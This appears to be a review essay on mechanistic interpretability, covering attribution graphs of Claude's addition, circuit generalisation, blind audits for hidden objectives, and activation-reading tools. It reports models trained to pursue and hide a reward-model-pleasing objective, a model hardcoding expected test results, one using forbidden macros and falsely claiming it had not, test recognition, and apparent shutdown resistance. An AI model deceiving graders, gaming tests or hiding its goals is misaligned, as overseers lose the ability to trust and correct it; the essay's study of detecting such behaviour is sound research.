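### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

This method comes closest to the completeness of the clock arithmetic study in the addition example. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph contains two main parallel routes. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

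The route for last digits relies on what the researchers call lookup-table features. One of these is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, much as a child might know that entry in an addition table. A simple argument shows why the network needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is positive. Write T(a, b) for its total on the sum a + b, where *a* and *b* contribute separately. Then

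T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4).

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one total on the right is positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the route for last digits but left the rough size mostly intact, and the network confidently answered 98. The last digit looks like the result of adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the network answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the first result, and their account is incomplete because it does not explain the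 second.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They think the network learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do it.

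A reader who believed Claude's description of how it adds would have a mental model that is correct about every sum, but she would not find the step that carries the 1 inside the network. She would probably also remember the description better than the true account, because it resembles the method people remember from school.

### How far the addition circuit reaches

Ameisen and colleagues extended their analysis from 36 + 59 to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they looked only at features active on these sums, most of the fixed connections between them made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Together, these connections form a general circuit, and the graph for 36 + 59 shows one case of it.

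Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6 + 9 feature was active in texts that do not look like sums. One was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the network's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

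A person who learned this feature's role from a sum could use it to predict an error in a bibliography, so this part of the explanation applies well beyond the original sum. She would still need to know how the network recognises that a journal's volume number calls for addition, and the researchers leave that question open.

The researchers also misread these features when they relied on ordinary text. They thought the 6 + 9 feature detected sums ending in 5, because of the words that followed its activations, and corrected the label only after seeing its activity on all 10,000 sums. Nobody can run every request that a network might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch.

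In most other cases, the researchers know less about how far a circuit holds beyond the prompts studied. The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which their graphs gave satisfying insight. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied. Either the network does not always plan, or the substitute model lacked features for some of the planned words.

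### From one prompt to all prompts

A description that held for every prompt would need connections that do not depend on the prompt. The substitute has some, because its features read and write along fixed directions, which gives each pair a fixed weight, V. But with millions of features sharing the same activations, nearly every pair has some connection by accident, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight that has no effect.

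Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out these accidents by adjusting each weight according to how often the features occur together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is the average over a large body of text. If *s* and *t* are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. Many more of the remaining connections then made sense.

If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection between them, even though it may matter a great deal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the network responds that it cannot find a record of him. The researchers found this mechanism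 by comparing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin, and could make the network invent a sport for Batkin by strengthening the features for known answers.

Attention is a bigger gap. The original graphs take as given where each head attends, so they fail to explain outputs that depend mainly on that. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but did not show how the network identified 1945 as correct. Explaining attention means considering pairs of features, one at the attending word and one at the word it attends to, and a thousand features at each word make a million pairs.

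The corrections can also take the place of most of the explanation. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an unexplained error. A substitute trained on ordinary text may be least faithful on the unusual inputs that safety researchers care about most.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs may therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and the researchers describe the generalisation they found as only a lower bound.

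Researchers have made progress on several of these problems since March 2025. Later that year, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic also released tools for building graphs of openly available language models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, researchers from five organisations worked together to replicate and extend the method. Their work makes it less likely that the method works only on Anthropic's networks, but mainly gives people more graphs.

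In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to read in full. However, the models were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues class this work with other attempts to make networks interpretable by design. It may be easier to build a network that people can understand than to find an understandable description of an existing one. Companies would still have to accept the loss of ability, or use the readable network to explain a stronger one.

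### After more training and at larger sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues tested most directly whether circuits carry over. They tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including the one about Mary and John, through 300 billion tokens of training in language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads performing a given role sometimes changed during training, and the size of the circuits fluctuated, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Similar algorithms also appeared in networks of different sizes.

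So whether a person's knowledge of a circuit stays true after more training depends on what they learned. "Head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" may become false, but "Some heads mark the repeated name and others copy the remaining one" is more likely to stay true. Hu and colleagues conclude from this study and others that an explanation may be stable at the level of the computation while the individual parts change. They see a parallel in Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features still shared a region of activation space.

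The algorithm itself did vary in the clock and pizza results, but Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the settings, while Tigges and colleagues studied networks from one family, with similar designs and the same training data. Perhaps algorithms carry over when the design and training stay the same. Neither study shows what happens when developers fine-tune a network to hold conversations or to refuse requests, the kind of retraining that users are most likely to notice.

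The abstract description of the circuit carries over best to new versions of the model, but it led to wrong expectations about sentences that repeat both names. A detailed account of the connections would have done better on those sentences but would have gone out of date sooner. A researcher who wants an understanding that covers more prompts and also carries over may have to remember the algorithm and look up the components in each new version.

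### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Suppose two units both copy a network's input, and the output is the larger of their activations. A circuit containing only the first unit reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only the second. Two researchers could each find a different circuit, test it on all inputs and report complete success, but disagree about where the computation happens.

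Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used tiny networks that compute simple logical functions, so they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, several fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

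Tiny networks are a special case, and a larger one might have fewer explanations that pass every test, or many more. Either way, the result means that a circuit that passes should be treated as one candidate explanation among possibly several. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. This is partly reassuring for mental models, because two people can use different accounts and both predict well. But it is a problem when the accounts agree on every test run so far and disagree about the next case.

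*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the three versions of the two-unit network could not be told apart at x = 2 until someone forced the silent unit on. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions cannot tell apart.

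They also want claims to match the type of evidence. They use the example of a network that refuses some requests and has been tricked, or jailbroken, into answering others:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of activations predicts refusal | Someone can read refusal off that layer | Whether the network uses the pattern to refuse |
| Changing the activations changes how often the network refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
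| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have led to refusal | A claim about that run of the network | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Circuit studies usually provide evidence of the kind in the middle row, but readers often draw a stronger conclusion. For example, a study may show that suppressing certain heads changes the network's answer on the sentences tested, and readers may conclude that those heads are how the network does the task.

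A researcher can run the same prompt through a network again with a different intervention and see what happens, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient a different drug at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about networks when they consider claims about what would have happened on the same prompt largely unverifiable without special data. The main limit is the number of prompts and interventions that nobody has run. For those, the researcher needs a reason to expect the same mechanism, which successful runs alone do not provide.

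Hu and colleagues focus more on what an intervention reveals about a component's role. If switching off a head changes the answer, the head matters, but it might be finding the name, copying it, or merely keeping other heads working. They advise researchers to state what operation they think the component performs and to predict which later activations should and should not change. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether name movers copy names in general. The three name movers passed the test on over 95 per cent of samples, compared with fewer than 20 per cent for an average head.

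### When circuit findings become a mental model

The number of circuits a researcher has studied is a poor guide to whether she has a mental model. The clock arithmetic account is a single finding, yet anyone who has learned it can predict a whole network. She could read a hundred attribution graphs about capitals, poems and medical diagnoses, and have an explanation for each, without being able to predict what the next graph will look like.

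An account of a circuit seems to give someone a mental model of the network only if she knows which inputs it covers and some that it does not, and can use it on a case before seeing the result. The addition circuit meets both conditions reasonably well for sums of numbers below 100. Someone who knows it can say which features should be active for 47 + 28 and what suppressing one of them would probably do, though the unexpected 91 shows that her predictions about interventions will sometimes be wrong. The circuit for Mary and John supports a mental model of one type of sentence, and nobody knew the limits of that model until other researchers changed the sentences.

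The Dallas explanation falls between an episode and a mental model. The graph for Oakland had the same shape, and replacing Texas with California worked, so a reader has some reason to expect the same route for Chicago and Illinois. She has less reason to expect it for the capital of the country containing Lyon, because replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes took a stronger intervention in the researchers' experiments. She can't generalise from the explanation of the refused malware request, because most of its nodes were errors.

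Researchers could test whether they have a persistent model of a network, or only explanations of its outputs, by sketching the main routes of a graph before computing it and counting how often they were right. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in a new graph within ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear in an hour or two. This shows skill at reading graphs, but not that researchers can predict what the graphs will contain. Lindsey and colleagues also say that many of their results surprised them, and that they did not formally record their hypotheses in advance.

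## Understanding held by teams and tools in practice

Interpretability researchers rarely work alone or from memory. They keep notes, run software on the network when a question comes up, and ask colleagues who are likely to know the answer. An organisation can therefore benefit a lot from interpretability even if nobody in it has a mental model of the network. The lasting understanding may be in a tool or a team's way of working, while individuals get explanations when they ask for them.

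### A blind audit by four teams

For the Anthropic study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The teams did not know how the researchers had instilled the objective. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

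*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The trainers first had the network learn from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the network to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

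The three teams with full access found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to reveal the objective. It's hard to say how much interpretability contributed, because all three teams could also search the data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes with this network depended crucially on being able to do so.

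The audit answered one question about one network, and the answer explained behaviours that had seemed unrelated, such as putting chocolate in an omelette and being reluctant to recommend doctors. Anyone who knows the cause can predict other oddities, so the winning teams gained something close to a mental model of the network's misbehaviour. But the network is used only for research, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later researchers kept the network as a test for new tools. They also kept some of the techniques, such as having the network write the user's next message, which may contain information withheld from its own replies.

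In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 networks with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each network 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

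With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied fragments of text for the network to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the network. Tools that used the network's activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of networks. On networks trained harder not to confess, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

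Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One network cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. A more capable model might have made the connection, but any user of the tool would still have to work out what its output means.

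### Judging a network before release

AI companies publish system cards, documents that report how they tested a new language model. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports that it tried attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) as practical tools for investigating the network's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations from that assessment in which they used a tool that puts activations into words.

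Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the network represented the user's first language as Russian long before it wrote any Russian. In one prompt, the network still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger. They began to suspect the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

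In the other investigation, the researchers rigged the network's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The network reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Both the descriptions and an attribution graph indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. Signs that it had detected something wrong appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had not been planning to deceive.

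The Russian case produced general knowledge, because anyone preparing training data for a language model can check that prompts and answers are in the same language. The calculator case mainly answered a question about one conversation. That answer is still useful before a release, because a network that relies on its own arithmetic calls for a different response from one that lies.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a more worrying example. During training, the network had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader, though it did not write this anywhere. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, the researchers also examined features with labels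 such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such a feature can provide evidence when it is active, but its inactivity is weaker evidence because features can fail to respond to some of the cases their labels describe.

*Section 4a*, another of these summaries, describes how Anthropic organised the work. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before staff could use it in tools that act on a computer, and they ran about twelve lines of testing in parallel. They found no coherent harmful goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later, when staff used the network under monitoring. Working in parallel lets a large team run many tests in a day, but it doesn't help much with behaviours nobody has thought to test for.

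A network may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, so evaluators look for signs of this in what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in the activations of Opus 4.6 instead. On 10 of 16 evaluations, their tool flagged signs of recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the network never mentioned a test. The measure is rough, since it also flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding conversations and, on one evaluation, found less awareness than the network openly expressed. Even so, it is worth remembering when testing later networks that a network's text can understate what it has recognised.

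Anthropic's methods have carried over from one network to the next more clearly than its findings. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports internal probing much like that in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relies on the company's earlier judgment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, reporting that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Reusing the judgment is a sensible way to save work, provided that the tests would detect an important difference between the two networks.

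*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* gives a reason for caution about such tests. It points out that the AI systems that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Human colleagues can share assumptions too, but they usually haven't learned from nearly the same training data.

### Seven weeks in the lead

People have little time to form a mental model of the most capable network before another overtakes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index, found in 2026 that the language models topping the index held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

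People keep using networks for longer than seven weeks, and the new leader often comes from another company. But a single company also releases new versions quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026. A researcher who spent two months learning how Opus 4.6 handled some task might have finished just as her colleagues moved on to its successor.

When networks are replaced often, tools that are quick to rebuild have an advantage. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their tool for a network with 8 billion weights in ten hours on a single high-end chip, which is faster than anyone could relearn a network. Knowledge that carries over, such as the general procedure that several networks use for a task, also becomes more valuable, because it gives a researcher a better idea of what to ask the rebuilt tool.

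### Should researchers still aim to understand the whole network?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team, led by Neel Nanda, who also led the clock arithmetic study, now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest method first. For example, when Google's language model Gemini seemed to resist being switched off, team members read its written reasoning and reworded the prompt. They concluded that unclear instructions, rather than a drive for self-preservation, explained its behavior.

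The best argument for this approach is that it lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Someone working towards a complete account of a network can believe for years that she is making progress, because there is no complete account to compare hers with. With a task such as detecting harmful requests, researchers can find out within weeks whether a method works. The team learned this when a simple classifier did better than its sparse autoencoders. The AuditBench results also support the pragmatists, since inspecting activations helped less than asking better questions.

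Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on networks with mostly zero weights, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, so he thought they were giving up too early. The best reason to continue is that a task can measure progress only on a problem someone has already identified. A programmer who patches each fault without finding its cause will not be ready for the next one. Likewise, a team with an excellent detector for known kinds of deception may fail to catch a new kind, which people who knew how the network worked might anticipate.

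AuditBench also supports this side. Tools that helped on networks trained with documents often failed on networks trained with example conversations, so success on one set of problems was a poor predictor of success on the next. But Gao's argument depends on researchers making enough progress in time. A half-finished account of a network may not be any better than a detector for predicting a new kind of deception. The pragmatic case is stronger for a company deciding this month whether to release a network, but weaker as a plan for the whole field, because researchers won't find out whether a full account is possible unless some of them work on one.

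The dispute only partly matches the distinction between explanations of single outputs and mental models. A pragmatic team could choose to predict what a network will do on unfamiliar prompts, and would then need people with good mental models of it. An ambitious team could produce an enormous diagram that nobody has learned.

### Tools that put activations into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post announcing the tool used in the Opus 4.6 assessment, notes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs still produce complex outputs. Tools that answer in ordinary language could let far more people examine what is inside a network.

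An activation oracle is a copy of the network with extra training. Researchers run the original network on a prompt and save some of its activations. They then give the oracle a question in English, with a placeholder for each saved activation, and add the saved activation to the oracle's own:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here v is the saved activation, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 4, the formula scales v to length 10 before adding it, so that neither vector dominates the sum.

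Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, which included yes/no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on networks that gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from any network with a secret.

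Karvonen and colleagues accept that using an oracle means giving up the ability to "build cumulative understanding" of how networks process information. Researchers can combine the parts of a circuit with other findings, but an oracle's answer comes without any of the reasoning behind it. Oracles also tend to answer even without good evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. Researchers can ask several times and keep only answers that mostly agree, but this will not remove an error that the oracle makes every time.

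The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed does not need a question. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation h. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. The descriptions removed 60 to 80 per cent of it.

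This formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain falsehoods. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. It was more reliable about general themes and about claims that it repeated for several neighbouring words, so the researchers learned to give those more weight. They also tested descriptions by editing them. In the description of a planned rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words to match, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the network's activations. The network changed its rhyme about half the time.

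They then had an AI agent use the tool to investigate the network from the March 2025 audit. The agent could find the hidden objective without access to training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. But this depended on which layer the researchers chose. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network referred to reward-model bias in general, while those from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not their common cause.

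The wording of a question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool to answer questions, simple rewording moved its scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" can produce different verdicts on the same activation. In one case, the tool confidently attributed an answer about bypassing electronic locks to the unrelated aim of making a brand name memorable. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than errors in unprompted descriptions, because the question gives the tool a basis for a plausible explanation.

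Rebuilding a tool for each new version of a network can also make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained networks to keep a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf", and then trained a new oracle on each network. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original network, before it had any secret, named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a network with a different secret and only 35 per cent for those trained on a network with the same secret.

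The researchers could still detect the word inside the oracle, even though the oracle did not report it. The study covered only five words and one family of networks, and the differences were smaller for networks that refused outright to discuss their secret. Still, a company that retrained its oracle to match its latest network could make the oracle worse at finding what that network conceals.

The evidence that oracles help in complete investigations is mixed. In AuditBench, the agent found one network's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. However, Barez and colleagues report later work in which oracles gave AI investigators no clear gains.

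### When the network does the teaching

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In this approach, a language model explains itself to a user over a long conversation, much as a tutor would. Besides answering her questions, it tracks what she knows and where she is confused, and uses this to help her form a better mental model of the language model.

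Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that has strategies no human has discovered. A tutor could notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, name the unfamiliar strategy, and set puzzles just beyond her ability. They also imagine researchers talking to a network while altering its activations, much as brain surgeons talk to a patient during surgery to find out which areas matter for speech.

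Of the tools discussed here, this one aims most directly to give users an understanding they keep. The proposal also fits Lynch's view that people have to grasp connections for themselves, since a good tutor makes the learner do some of the work, but its examples are hypothetical. In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built a chat assistant that takes a plain-language question about a network, chooses a suitable interpretability tool and explains the result. This makes the tools easier to use, but the paper is a demonstration without a user study, so we don't know what users learn or remember.

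Kim and colleagues acknowledge that what a user learns from a conversation with a network depends on what she already knows, what she happens to ask and how the network replies. Two researchers could talk to the same network and leave with different accounts of it, and a third could not repeat either conversation exactly. By contrast, everyone who criticises a circuit diagram sees the same diagram. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. This would help people find disagreements, but if the network's account of itself was wrong, the summary would be wrong too.

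A model's account of its own behavior may well be wrong, as Claude's was when it claimed to add by carrying the 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have little insight into why they behave as they do. A model acting as a patient tutor could make a false account clearer and easier to remember. By tracking what a user finds convincing, it could also add more to her feeling of understanding than to her actual understanding.

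Kim and colleagues would assess the user by asking her to predict the network's behaviour on new examples. This test would not reveal that a user wrongly believed Claude carried the 1 unless some questions were about interventions, such as what happens when researchers suppress the features for the 6 in 36.

The approach also relies on a cooperative network. Kim and colleagues recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work, where a network might deceive its questioner. They hope that altering a network's activations would make it harder for the network to keep up a lie, but nobody has shown that this would reliably expose deception.

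### Who understands when the tool does the inferring?

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski argue that scientists do part of their thinking with external aids such as equations, diagrams and simulations. On their account, to understand something is to be able to draw correct what-if inferences about it, and people often use these aids to do so. The aids extend a person's reasoning, so needing them does not show a lack of understanding.

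This fits a researcher with an attribution graph very well. She replaces Texas with California on the graph, follows the arrows, and concludes that the answer should become "Sacramento". With the graph she doesn't have to remember everything, but she makes the inference herself. If she instead asked an oracle what would happen and it replied "Sacramento", she would have the same correct answer, but the oracle would have made the inference, by steps that no one can follow.

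Saying that the researcher and the oracle understand the network together makes understanding too easy. A person with a box that gives the correct output of the two-unit network for any value of *x* could answer every question about the network's outputs, even if the box simply contained the network. If that counted as understanding, everyone who could run a language model would already understand its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because a person who only reads answers off a box knows nothing about the mechanisms.

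A stricter proposal is that a person understands only what she could still do without the tool. This gives the right result for the box and explains why studies of retention remove the explanation before the test. But it rules out too many people. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in her head surely understands multiplication. The proposal would also count against an astronomer, who cannot observe a new galaxy without a telescope, and an interpretability researcher, who cannot see a single activation without software. Yet it would credit understanding to someone who had memorised the box's answers for a hundred inputs, since she could still give them without the box, even if she knew nothing about the two units.

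The usual reply to the strict proposal is that science has always relied on instruments and other people. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. None of them could have done or checked all the work alone, yet physicists clearly understand particles.

Hardwig's example is better evidence about knowledge than about understanding, because he was asking how people can know things without having all the evidence for them. The physicists in his example also did more than trust one another. Each understood some part of the experiment, and presumably enough about the rest to see how the parts fitted together and whom to ask when a result looked odd. A team auditing a network can work the same way, with one member who is good at interpreting features and another who knows the training data. A newcomer who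 types questions into an oracle depends on others just as much but contributes far less.

A fairer test would let the researcher use the software that displays activations, but require her to predict what the oracle or the attribution graph will show before she runs it. An examiner could also slip in a false output and see whether she notices. For the network that answered in Russian, he might ask what would happen if "champagne" replaced "vodka". If she had only read that the network associates vodka with Russian, she would expect an English answer, but if she understood that it was inferring the user's native language from many small cues, she would expect Russian again.

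The examiner could test a team's understanding by removing one of its members. Suppose the engineer who traced the Russian answers to the training data changes jobs. If her colleagues remember only that she fixed a bug, the company keeps the corrected data but loses the understanding, even though nobody has forgotten anything. If they have instead added an automatic check for mismatched languages and know why it is there, they could recognise the same fault in the next network, even in a form the check does not cover.
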